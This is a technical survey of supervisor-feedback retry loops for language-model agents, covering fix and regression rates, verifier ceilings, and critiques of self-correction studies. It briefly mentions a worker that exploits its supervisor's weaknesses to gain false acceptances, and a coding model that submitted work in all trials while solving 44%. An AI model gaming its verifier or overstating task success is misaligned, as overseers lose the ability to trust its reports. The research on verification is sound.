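# Supervisor feedback and retry loops for language-model agents: when critique of reasoning improves answers

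## How a supervised retry loop works

A large language model writes by drawing one word-piece at a time from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. A supervised retry loop tries to exploit this variation with two models, a worker and a supervisor. The worker attempts a task, and the supervisor either accepts the attempt or writes down what is wrong with it. After a rejection, the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The loop doesn't retrain either model, so any improvement has to come from the exchange between them.

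The supervised retry loop has several names. *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a short guide from Anthropic, calls it the evaluator-optimizer workflow and recommends it when the criteria are clear and feedback demonstrably improves responses. Researchers call the two roles actor and critic, or performer and supervisor. The idea spread with Reflexion and Self-Refine, two systems from 2023 in which a model acts on written feedback about its earlier attempt.

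### One loop, step by step

Peng and Lai, in *Reasoning as a Team*, describe a loop with all the usual parts. Two workers answer questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Each worker writes a thought, takes an action (a search, a lookup or the submission of a final answer), reads the result, and repeats. These thoughts, actions and results make up its reasoning trace. The supervisor receives both complete traces but has no search tool, so it can judge only whether a trace is coherent, draws reasonable inferences from the evidence it contains, and covers every step. It must then either accept an answer or request a retry with a specific suggestion, such as revisiting two sources that conflict. The loop ends after three retries, even if the supervisor has not accepted an answer.

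Targeted feedback is a critique of a specific fault in the current attempt, rather than general advice or a bare rejection. The retry budget is the maximum number of further attempts.

Most loops have a single worker. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) gives a nine-line algorithm for this kind of loop. The worker produces a trace, the supervisor comments on it, and the program returns the answer if a stopping rule is met. Otherwise, the worker generates a new trace from the question, the previous trace and the comments. If the rounds run out, the algorithm returns the final trace, which the supervisor has not read.

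Suppose a museum charges 12 euros for an adult and 7 for a child, and a group of ten pays 95 euros. The worker is asked how many are children. It reasons that ten adults would pay 120 euros, that the group paid 25 less, that each child saves 7 euros, and that 25 divided by 7 is about 3.6, so there must be 4 children. The supervisor rejects the answer and explains that the third step is wrong, because swapping an adult for a child saves only the difference between the two prices. In the second round, the worker receives the question, its old trace and this comment. It replaces the 7 with a 5, gets 5 children, and checks that 60 plus 35 makes 95. The supervisor accepts the answer, and the loop stops with most of its allowed rounds unused.

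This one success doesn't show that the comment caused the correction. The worker might have reached 5 on a blind retry, a new attempt from the original question without seeing the old trace or any feedback. Or it might have needed only a failure notice, a message saying only that 4 was wrong.

### What the designer has to choose

The critic can be the worker itself. When one model writes, criticises and revises with no tools, answer labels or human help, the process is usually called *intrinsic self-correction*. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) treats it as the direct test of whether a model can find its own mistakes. Peng and Lai use one model for all the roles, under different instructions. Chen pairs the worker with either the same model set to reason at greater length or a different, typically stronger model. Other critics have resources of their own. *Sailing by the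 Stars* (2025), a survey, sorts these critics into models trained to criticise, external knowledge such as retrieved documents, and tools such as search engines and code interpreters.

Designers also disagree about what the critic should read. Chen's supervisor comments on individual steps of the trace, and a comparison condition restricts the same supervisor to the final answer. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* documentation describes a commercial feature in which a grader instead checks the finished work against a rubric (a written list of criteria), using a separate context window so that the worker's choices do not influence it. A trace shows where an argument went wrong, but it can also lead the critic into the same error.

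Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, publish a complete run of the Anthropic feature. The worker had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, and the grader ran on the same model with the same tools. The grader rejected the first draft for two faults, one of which was citing a news article for a net-loss figure when the rubric required a company's annual or quarterly report. The second draft cited a page on the US securities regulator's site, but the grader identified the page as a press release and rejected that draft too. It passed the third. This is a single run in a vendor's tutorial, so it doesn't show how often the method works. Nowicki and Bhat also warn that the default failure is a grader that approves everything, in which case the loop never runs.

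On a retry, the worker may see its failed attempt, the feedback, both or neither. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the messages they use for programming tasks. The failure notice reads "Your previous solution failed the hidden tests. Please revise the code." The fuller version lists one or two of the failed tests, with the call each test made, the expected result and the actual result. With either message, the worker also sees all its earlier attempts. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) compares such prompts with a blind retry, partly because of anchoring, a worker's tendency to reproduce its failed attempt when it can see that attempt.

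A loop also needs a rule for what to return when its budget runs out. Chen's loop returns the latest attempt. Anthropic's allows three iterations by default and at most twenty, then gives the worker one final turn that is not graded. *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (2026), a method for questions about images, first looks for an answer in the unfinished trace. If it finds none, it asks the model the plain question again and flags the result as less reliable. It exhausted its budget of three on 2.1% of questions in one benchmark and 4.7% in another. The rule matters more for a loop that often exhausts its budget, because the latest attempt may not be the best.

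### The four outcomes of a retry

A retry changes accuracy only when it turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The fix rate is the share of retried wrong answers that become right, and the regression rate is the share of retried right answers that become wrong. A right answer is retried only if the supervisor rejects it, which is called a false alarm, so without false alarms no right answers would become wrong.

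In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a model called Nemotron-3-Super wrote 64 solutions to each of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and got 1,536 of the 1,920 right. A panel of four other models read every trace and flagged 877 of them. Nemotron then retried the problem for each flagged trace, given the old trace and the panel's findings.

| | Right after the retry | Wrong after the retry |
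|---|---|---|
| Wrong before (372) | 181 | 191 |
| Right before (505) | 487 | 18 |

The fix rate is 181 out of 372, or 48.7%, and the regression rate is 18 out of 505, or 3.6%. The net gain of 163 correct answers raises accuracy over the whole set from 80.0% to 88.5%. The panel missed another 12 wrong answers, so they were not retried.

The panel flagged 505 right answers, about a third of the total. Judged by the final answer, all of these are false alarms, but that standard is a little harsh because a trace can contain a real mistake and still reach the right number. The false alarms did limited damage here because the worker nearly always returned to its original answer. If it had changed right answers more often when flagged, much of the gain would have been lost.

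Other studies use different names for these rates. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) uses "recovery rate" and "harm rate", and *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses "correction" and "corruption". A harm rate over all initially correct answers also differs from a regression rate over only those that a supervisor rejected. The 3.6% above would be 1.2% if calculated over all initially correct answers.

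### Pass@k and the need to recognise success

Work on repeated attempts usually reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A worker that gets a question right 30% of the time has a pass@4 of 1 − 0.7⁴, about 76%.

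To calculate pass@k for a whole benchmark, one has to apply the formula to each question and then average the results. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that applying the formula to the average success rate overstates the result whenever questions differ in difficulty. The error can be large. If the worker solves half the questions 60% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is still 30%, but its pass@4 is only about 49%.

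In practice p is unknown. Researchers draw n attempts, count the c right ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k would include at least one of them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard estimator:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 right answers in 10 attempts, the estimate for k = 4 is 1 − 70/210, or 67%.

A retry loop needs a way to recognise the right attempt. Bay and Yearick name a few areas where one exists: code with a test suite, proofs with a proof assistant (a program that checks each inference), and numerical answers with a key. In other areas, a person or a model has to choose. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), if the selector picks correctly in a share v of the cases where a right attempt exists, delivered accuracy is v times pass@k, so extra attempts can never push it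 above v.

In a supervised retry loop, the supervisor judges whether each answer is correct and stops the loop when it accepts one. If the supervisor never errs and the worker starts afresh on each of up to three retries, the loop's accuracy is exactly pass@4, the probability that at least one of four attempts is correct, even without any written feedback.

### Criticism and outside checks

Supervisors make mistakes, so it matters whether a loop has an outside check, meaning a source of truth other than a model's opinion, such as hidden tests, a proof checker or an answer key. Jarmak (2026) reports in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that one model submitted work in 100% of its trials on programming tasks but had solved 44% according to an external test. A supervisor that treated submission as a sign of success would have accepted all of that work.

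Experiments can use an outside check in several ways, and papers are not always clear about which. Nearly every study uses one to score the results, which does not help the loop. Wang and colleagues used the AIME answer key this way, while the panel worked without it. A check that also decides which attempts get a retry helps a great deal, because the loop then never reopens a right answer and there are no regressions to measure. Yen and colleagues' protocol uses a check this way and stops at the first success, though on some of their benchmarks a model with a rubric judges success. A check can also supply the feedback, either as raw test output or through a critic that has read the grading criteria. The critique then contains information that careful reading alone could not have produced. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) notes that earlier successes of self-correction relied either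 on oracle answers (access to the truth) or on weak first answers.

### Three places a gain can come from

When a loop raises accuracy, the gain may come from the extra attempt, from the knowledge that the first answer was wrong, or from the content of the critique. Experiments separate these sources by varying what the worker receives.

| Condition | Another attempt | Told that it failed | Told what was wrong |
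|---|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | yes | no | no |
| Failure notice | yes | yes | no |
| Targeted feedback | yes | yes | yes, if the critique is correct |

The comparison is less clean than the table suggests. The worker usually sees the failed attempt along with the failure notice, so anchoring on that attempt can hide any benefit of the notice. Knowing that an attempt failed can also help in two ways. The worker can rule out the failed answer, which improves a random guess among four options from a one-in-four chance to one in three. The loop can keep the right answers and retry only the wrong ones. A blind retry that runs only after a failed test already provides this second benefit, even though the worker learns nothing.

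Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no blind-retry condition, so their rise from 80.0% to 88.5% mixes all three sources. Their design does isolate the effect of the panel's explanations and severity ratings. Accuracy on the flagged traces was 71.2% when the worker was told only which steps the panel had flagged, and 76.2% when it also received the explanations and ratings.

Verma's results show how leaving out blind retries can mislead a study of feedback. A small coding model of 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of a set of short programming tasks at the first attempt. With up to eight retries, each showing it the failed program and the test output, it reached 68.8%. With the same number of blind retries, it reached 74.9%. A study that compared feedback only with no retry would have attributed a 12-point gain to the feedback. For a model of 7 billion parameters, the difference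 between retries with feedback and blind retries was not statistically significant.

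## What probability theory says about when a loop can help

One formula gives a loop's accuracy from the fix rate, the regression rate and the supervisor's mistakes. Let p be the worker's accuracy at the first attempt, s the share of wrong answers that the supervisor flags, and f the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. Write r for the fix rate and b for the regression rate. A wrong answer becomes right only if the supervisor flags it and the retry succeeds, which adds (1 − p)sr to accuracy. A right answer becomes wrong only if the supervisor flags it and the retry spoils it, which costs pfb. After one round, accuracy is

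$$p' = p + (1-p)sr - pfb.$$

Suppose the supervisor flags s = 75% of wrong answers and f = 20% of right ones, and the worker then fixes r = 40% of the flagged wrong answers and spoils b = 25% of the flagged right ones. A wrong answer then has a 30% chance of becoming right, and a right answer has a 5% chance of becoming wrong. A worker that starts at 60% accuracy gains 12 points, loses 3 and ends at 69%. A worker that starts at 90% gains 3 points, loses 4.5 and ends at 88.5%. The rates are the same for both workers, but the better one has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones that it can spoil. The loop breaks even at a starting accuracy of p = sr/(sr + fb), which here is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%.

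*Correction and Corruption* expresses the same condition as a ratio. The chance of fixing a wrong answer must be more than p/(1 − p) times the chance of spoiling a right one. That ratio is 3 when accuracy, p, is 75% and 19 when it is 95%. At 95%, a loop that spoils more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. The paper applies this analysis to a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school maths problems, leaving only nine wrong answers to fix. After it reviewed its own work, its score fell to 183. When an answer key was used to protect the right answers from revision, the score rose to 195.

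*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives the four-rate formula in terms of errors and points out that if a worker never learned a fact, telling it that its answer is wrong leaves the fix rate near zero. The supervisor could flag every such error without raising accuracy, unless it also supplied the correct value.

The formula is exact for the data used to measure the rates, but the rates may not carry over to other tasks. *Correction and Corruption* tested this on arithmetic problems of five depths, where greater depth means more nested operations. One model solved each problem alone and again after reading another model's solution. When the mix of depths stayed the same, rates from two sets of problems predicted accuracy on a third set with an average error of 0.8 points. For problems of a single depth, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate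 rates for each depth reduced it to 3.8.

The rates may also change as workers improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. In its sample, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, which more often set the problem up wrongly. These models are older, and the explanation is a hypothesis. If it holds, the 90% worker above would probably have a fix rate below 40% and lose more than 1.5 points.

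### The part that needs no critique

The one-round formula doesn't separate the value of the critique from the value of another attempt. To do that, one can work out what a blind retry would achieve. If all questions are equally hard and attempts are independent, a blind retry is right with probability p whatever came before. The fix rate is then p, the regression rate is 1 − p, and the formula reduces to

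$$p' = p + p(1-p)(s-f).$$

With the same supervisor, blind retries would raise the 60% worker to 73.2% and the 90% worker to about 95%, both better than the results with feedback. The 40% fix rate is only an illustration, and real blind retries do worse than this because wrong answers cluster on hard questions.

Under these assumptions, blind retries help as long as the supervisor is more likely to flag a wrong answer than a right one. The difference between these two probabilities, s − f, is called Youden's J in statistics, and *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) uses it to describe a verifier's reliability.

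### The ceiling on accepted answers

More retries don't remove the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the worker is right half the time, and the supervisor accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 75% of the time. If the worker starts afresh after each rejection, the next accepted answer has the same 75% chance of being right. In general the ceiling is

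$$C=\frac{p(1-f)}{p(1-f)+(1-p)(1-s)}.$$

A loop with a limited number of attempts falls short of the ceiling if it returns its last answer without checking it. With one attempt, accuracy is 50%. With two, the first answer is both right and accepted 45% of the time. The loop rejects the first answer and tries again 40% of the time, and half of those second answers are right, which brings accuracy to 65%. This first retry provides most of the available gain. A third attempt raises accuracy to 71% and a fourth to about 73%.

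False acceptances lower this ceiling much more than false alarms do, because a false acceptance ends the loop with a wrong answer, while a false alarm mostly just adds another attempt. If the supervisor accepted every right answer, the ceiling would rise only from 75% to 77%. If it instead halved the share of wrong answers it accepts, from 30% to 15%, the ceiling would rise to 86%. Useful feedback can also raise the ceiling. If it made 70% of retries right, 87.5% of accepted retries would be right.

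*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the same limit for agents that must complete a chain of steps. In the example above, the agent would need about 1.7 attempts per step on average. If it needed ten accepted steps in a row, each with a 75% chance of being right, it would get all ten right less than 6% of the time, so a supervisor that seems adequate for one question can be far too lenient for a long task.

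*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports that a verifier rejected 61% of invalid runs and 17% of correct ones on a set of retail tasks. About 40% of all runs were correct, compared with 58% of the runs the verifier accepted.

### What happens when attempts are not independent

The ceiling applies to one question, or to many questions of equal difficulty. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) models the more realistic case in which some tasks are easy and others hard. Its figures come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. Easy tasks made up 58% of the total, and the model solved them 87% of the time. It solved hard tasks 13% of the time. The supervisor was the benchmark's unit tests, which the paper modelled as accepting every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones.

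Each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. With these figures, one rejection raises the probability of a hard task from 42% to 83%. A program accepted at the first attempt is right 84% of the time, compared with 58% at the second attempt and 42% at the third. Unlimited retries on every task would bring overall accuracy to about 72%. Putting the average success rate into the ceiling formula would give 84%, which is too high.

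Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on real programs, using the original unit tests as the supervisor and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The researchers then scored a correct program as one point, a wrong one as minus four, and no program as zero. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison. The easy-and-hard model also puts the optimum at three or fewer for Llama 3.1 8B, but the paper gives no numerical measure of fit. The paper also doesn't explain why the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply with further attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama models.

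Systematic errors are the extreme case. If a worker always solves half the questions and always misreads the other half, every retry repeats the first result. Accuracy stays at 50% no matter how many retries the loop allows, even though the average rates are the same as in the 75% example.

Anchoring has a similar effect. If half of all retries in that example reproduce the previous answer and the rest are fresh attempts, accuracy after two attempts is 57.5% instead of 65%. Copying also gives a wrong answer more chances to be accepted. A supervisor that accepts a given wrong answer 30% of the time, at random, has a 66% chance of accepting it at least once in three reviews.

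Blind spots shared by the worker and supervisor reduce s. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this by multiplying the supervisor's detection rate by 1 − ρ, where ρ measures how far the supervisor's failures coincide with the worker's. If ρ were 0.6, a nominal detection rate of 75% would become 30%, and the break-even point in the first example would fall from 86% to 71%. The paper suggests, as a prediction to test, that a supervisor with a fresh context shares fewer of the worker's failures than a worker checking itself midway.

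*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) divides errors into those a verifier can detect and those it cannot. If a worker is wrong on 20% of questions and the supervisor cannot detect 40% of those errors, 8% of all answers will stay wrong even if the worker fixes every flagged answer.

Adding checks helps only if they fail on different answers. Suppose the loop in the 75% example accepted an answer only after it passed two checks. If the checks made independent mistakes, 90% of accepted answers would be right. If the same 30% of wrong answers passed both checks, only 73% would be right, slightly worse than with one check, because the second check would reject only right answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses the cases in between by letting the false-acceptance rate vary from one answer to another. In that case, errors that the worker tends to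 make and the supervisor nearly always accepts limit how much further checks can help.

Feedback creates another dependence, because the worker learns something from each rejection about what the supervisor will accept. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) points out that a worker can use this information to find the supervisor's weaknesses, so a supervisor that is reliable on isolated answers can accumulate false acceptances over a loop. A critique may therefore raise both the fix rate and the false-acceptance rate. The paper proposes a stopping procedure that keeps the expected share of false acceptances below a chosen level even when the worker adapts.

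### Models of repeated correction

Some loops send every answer back for another review, even if it passed the last one. The one-round formula can then be applied again and again. Let c be the chance that a wrong answer becomes right in one round and g the chance that a right answer becomes wrong. In a supervised loop, c is sr and g is fb. If both stay constant, accuracy after t rounds is

$$A_t=L-(1-c-g)^t(L-A_0),\qquad L=\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

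The limit L equals the break-even point, which is about 86% in the first example. A worker that starts at 60% reaches 69%, then 75%, then 79%, and keeps approaching 86%. A worker that starts at 90% declines towards the same figure.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for a model that revises its own answers. The paper expresses it in terms of the confidence level (1 − g) and the critique score (c), two measures from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). The theory assumes that the model sees only its latest answer and that both rates stay the same from round to round.

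The researchers estimated the rates from one round and compared the predicted curve with five rounds of actual revision. They tested some of the 64 combinations of eight models and eight datasets. The predicted and actual curves are close, but the paper gives no overall error figure. When the researchers set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy ended at the same level each time. The method only asked the question again, so the results provide little evidence about targeted feedback. When the prompt was "Are you sure?" instead, the same model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from round to round.

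Yang and colleagues also consider a perfect check that protects every right answer. Then g is zero, and the formula predicts that accuracy will approach 100%. This prediction requires every wrong answer to have some chance of correction, but some questions may be too hard for the worker. A constant c also becomes less plausible over many rounds, because the easier mistakes get fixed first and the hard ones remain.

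*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models revision as a Markov chain with two states, "right" and "wrong", in which the next state depends only on the current one. The limit is again c/(c + g). On five maths benchmarks, the predicted limits for a 7-billion-parameter model differed from the observed accuracies by an average of 2.88 points. The error was at most 0.1 points on three benchmarks, so it must have averaged about 7 points on the other two.

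Even the close matches may be weaker evidence than they look. The paper defines its baseline limit using switches observed in the same revision runs. In any long run of right and wrong answers, switches in the two directions occur almost equally often, so c/(c + g) is close to the overall share of right answers whether or not the Markov assumption holds. A stricter test would estimate the rates on one set of questions and use them to predict the outcome on another.

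*Correction and Corruption* tested this on two successive steps, in which one model revised its answer after reading a helper's solution and another model then checked and corrected the result. Within one set of problems, multiplying the two steps' transition rates predicted the combined rates with average gaps of 2 to 6 percentage points. With rates from other problem sets, the gaps were 10 to 17 points, but they fell to 2 to 3 points when the calculation gave less weight to starting conditions with few cases. Classifying answers only as right or wrong worked fairly well for common cases and poorly for rare ones.

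### Is checking easier than solving?

All these formulas depend on a supervisor that can tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual reason to expect this is that checking is easier than solving. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn the idea into a measurement, the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy of the answers the verifier keeps}-\text{accuracy of all answers}.$$

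More generally, the verifier may weight answers differently instead of keeping or discarding them. In the ceiling example, the gap is 25 points, from 50% to 75%. The gap is positive whenever the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Because the gap is a defined quantity, there is no curve to fit, and the experiments measure where it exists and how large it is.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from a range of open models and had models score them. For the Qwen-2 family, checking their own answers, two tasks gave very different results:

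| Task | Model size | Accuracy of all answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 7 billion parameters | 29.1% | at most 0.8 points |
| Trivia questions | 72 billion parameters | 41.5% | at most 0.3 points |
| Small sudoku puzzles | 7 billion parameters | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| Small sudoku puzzles | 72 billion parameters | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

Checking an answer to a trivia question is no easier than producing one. A model that doesn't know who wrote a book has little basis for judging a proposed author. A search tool helps because it lets the supervisor consult a source that the worker did not use.

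A completed sudoku grid is easy to check by looking for repeated numbers, but the model still has to do the check correctly. Filtering its answers nearly tripled the larger model's accuracy but didn't help the 7-billion-parameter model. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked sudoku.

How easy an answer is to check also depends on what is claimed about it. Checking that a delivery route is shorter than 100 kilometres only requires adding up the distances, but checking that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the best route. Likewise, a program can pass a set of tests and still fail on an input that nobody tested, as Stroebl and colleagues' hidden tests showed. A proof checker avoids this problem, although someone still has to state the right theorem.

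The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* made a similar distinction. It found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected themselves on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. Correction worked when reliable external feedback was available, or when an answer could be broken into parts that were easier to check separately.

When Song and colleagues varied the worker and the verifier separately, the gap grew with stronger verifiers and shrank with stronger workers, because stronger workers' errors were harder to detect. A supervisor that works well with today's worker may therefore need replacing when the worker improves. In the one-round formula, a better worker raises p and lowers s, and both changes reduce the possible gain.

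Combining different checks by the same model can still widen the gap. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap was 5.3 points when the model judged answers as correct or incorrect, and 2.8 points when it scored them from 1 to 10 after written reasoning. Keeping only answers that passed both checks raised the gap to 7.7 points. But repeating the process had limited value. When Song and colleagues trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, the gap on school maths problems fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

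## Comparisons of whole systems with and without a supervisor

The most direct test of a supervised loop is to compare its final scores with those of the same worker running alone. This shows whether the whole system helped on one set of tasks, but not which part caused the improvement. Several early results looked very different once other researchers tested the parts separately.

### Two workers and a supervisor on HotpotQA

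In Peng and Lai's loop, two workers can search for information. A supervisor, which can't search, reads their traces and may request up to three retries. The workers run on the same model with different persona prompts. One is told to reason boldly, with creative hypotheses and quick inferences, and the other to be cautious and check the evidence carefully.

In the paper's worked example, the bold worker stops too soon, while the cautious worker takes many steps without reaching a conclusion. The supervisor identifies these as complementary failures and requests a retry, which produces the right answer. Both faults are visible in the traces, so the supervisor can detect them without having the correct answer or looking anything up. An error would be much harder for it to detect in a tidy trace that relied on the wrong Wikipedia article. Peng and Lai chose this case to illustrate a success,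 and a simple instruction to keep going might have worked just as well.

The table gives exact-match scores, the percentage of questions on which the final answer is identical to the reference answer.

| Workers | Supervisor | Bold worker alone | Cautious worker alone | Supervised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-Chat | 47.0 | 42.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 38.5 | 34.0 | 40.5 |
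| Grok-3 | Grok-3 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 50.3 |
| Grok-3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 52.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 |

The bold worker was always the better of the two. The team outscored it by 1.5 points with DeepSeek-Chat and 2 points with GPT-4o-mini, but scored 1.7 points lower with Grok-3. Replacing only the supervisor in the Grok-3 team with DeepSeek-Chat brought the score back to 52.0.

Peng and Lai conclude that Grok-3 is a better worker than supervisor. DeepSeek-Chat was a weaker worker, yet the Grok workers did better under its supervision than under Grok-3's. If that holds up, skill at answering questions is a poor guide to skill at supervising. But the best supervised team only matched a single Grok worker, and it used much more computation, since a team can produce up to eight worker traces per question.

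A team can lose points when a worker adopts a wrong suggestion. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) includes HotpotQA traces in which strong models answered correctly on their own but switched after reading a teammate's wrong answer. One question asked whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter is the director from the US. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, and that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang". It then chose Wang too, "for consistency". These traces are selected failures, so they don't show how common the problem is, and Peng and Lai don't say whether the same problem explains Grok-3's loss.

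All the differences in the table are small. The paper doesn't give the number of test questions, but even with 1,000, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing two systems on the same questions removes some of that uncertainty. The paper's own scores vary by similar amounts between experiments. In a second experiment, Peng and Lai paired the bold worker with a "neutral" one. The bold GPT-4o-mini worker alone scored 41.0 in that experiment, up from 38.5 in the first and higher than the first experiment's supervised team (40.5). The supervised teams in the second experiment again gained with DeepSeek-Chat (2.9 points) and GPT-4o-mini (2.5), and lost with Grok-3 (3.5). This repeated pattern is weak evidence of a real effect.

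A supervisor that reads two traces can raise the score just by choosing well between them, so even a real gain may not come from its feedback. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, the cautious worker correctly answers 6 that the bold worker gets wrong. A supervisor that picks the cautious worker's answer on two of those six, and the bold worker's answer on all other questions, gains 2 points over the bold worker alone without any retries. Peng and Lai don't report how often their supervisor asked for a retry, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing and how much from criticism.

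The study also has no blind-retry condition. Adding one would take some care because the workers ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. A worker restarted from the same prompt would mostly produce the same output again.

### The early gains and the answer key

Peng and Lai's supervisor at least works without access to the answers. Some of the best-known early results depended on an answer key, and the two systems that popularised the idea show why this dependence matters.

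In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds. The average improvement over seven tasks was about 20 points, mostly from open-ended writing and coding tasks. In dialogue writing, for example, GPT-4's score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, but these are shares of a head-to-head comparison, meaning that the judge preferred the revised reply about three times out of four. On school maths problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, the three models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points.

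ChatGPT missed most of its errors, which explains the maths result. It got about a quarter of the problems wrong, but its feedback on 94% of its answers was that everything looked good, so it flagged at most about a quarter of its errors. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gains rose to 5 points or more.

Madaan and colleagues also varied the comments given to ChatGPT as it tried to make programs run faster. It succeeded on 23.9% of programs at the first attempt, 24.8% after rewriting without comments, 26.0% with generic comments and 27.5% with specific ones. On these figures, making the comments specific accounted for 1.5 of the 3.6 points gained.

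*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to agents. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short note about what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with the most recent notes in the prompt. This improved accuracy by 20% on 100 HotpotQA questions. Agents that retried without notes never solved a question they had failed at first, which suggests that the notes mattered. When the model was given the relevant passages, adding a written reflection improved accuracy by 8 points more than showing the model its previous trace.

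Between attempts, however, the program compared each answer with the reference answer and retried only the wrong ones. Anyone using such a system on a real question wouldn't have a reference answer. This objection applies less to Reflexion's test on simulated household tasks, where a simple rule restarted any attempt that kept repeating an action or ran past 30 actions. With notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, while an agent that restarted without notes stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial. The simulation still signalled when a task was complete, but some real tasks also provide this kind of outside check.

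In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much the answer key contributed. They ran the same kind of loop once using the answer key to decide when to stop and once leaving that decision to the model. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds of review on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

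| Model and benchmark | First answer | Answer key decides | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Accuracy rose in every row with the key and fell in every row without it. In the one-round formula, s is 1 and f is 0 with the key. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed more GSM8K answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Another possible cause of the steep fall on CommonsenseQA, suggested by Huang and colleagues, is that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so a request to find problems pushes the model towards another option.

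An answer key can produce large gains even if the feedback is worthless. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so a worker that guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried would fix half of its errors within two retries. Such guessing would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with feedback, and GPT-4's from 82.0% to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it reached with feedback.

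Huang and colleagues found two other flaws in earlier comparisons. One was that some methods were allowed more model responses per question than others. In a method called multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, debate scored 83.2% with six responses per question and 83.0% with nine. Taking the most common answer among independent attempts scored 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. Debate compared well only with a single attempt or a vote among fewer responses. Peng and Lai's comparison of a whole team with one worker has the same flaw.

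The other flaw was a weak first prompt. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, and the feedback prompt described the requirements more fully than the original prompt had. When Huang and colleagues reran the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after. The apparent benefit of criticism had come from instructions that could have been included in the first prompt.

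The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, by Kamoi and colleagues, extended this criticism to the wider literature. According to the summary in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, earlier work often overstated self-correction by using impractical set-ups or unfair evaluations. For example, a set-up is impractical if it uses an answer key that a real user wouldn't have, and an evaluation is unfair if its baseline is weak, whether deliberately or by accident.

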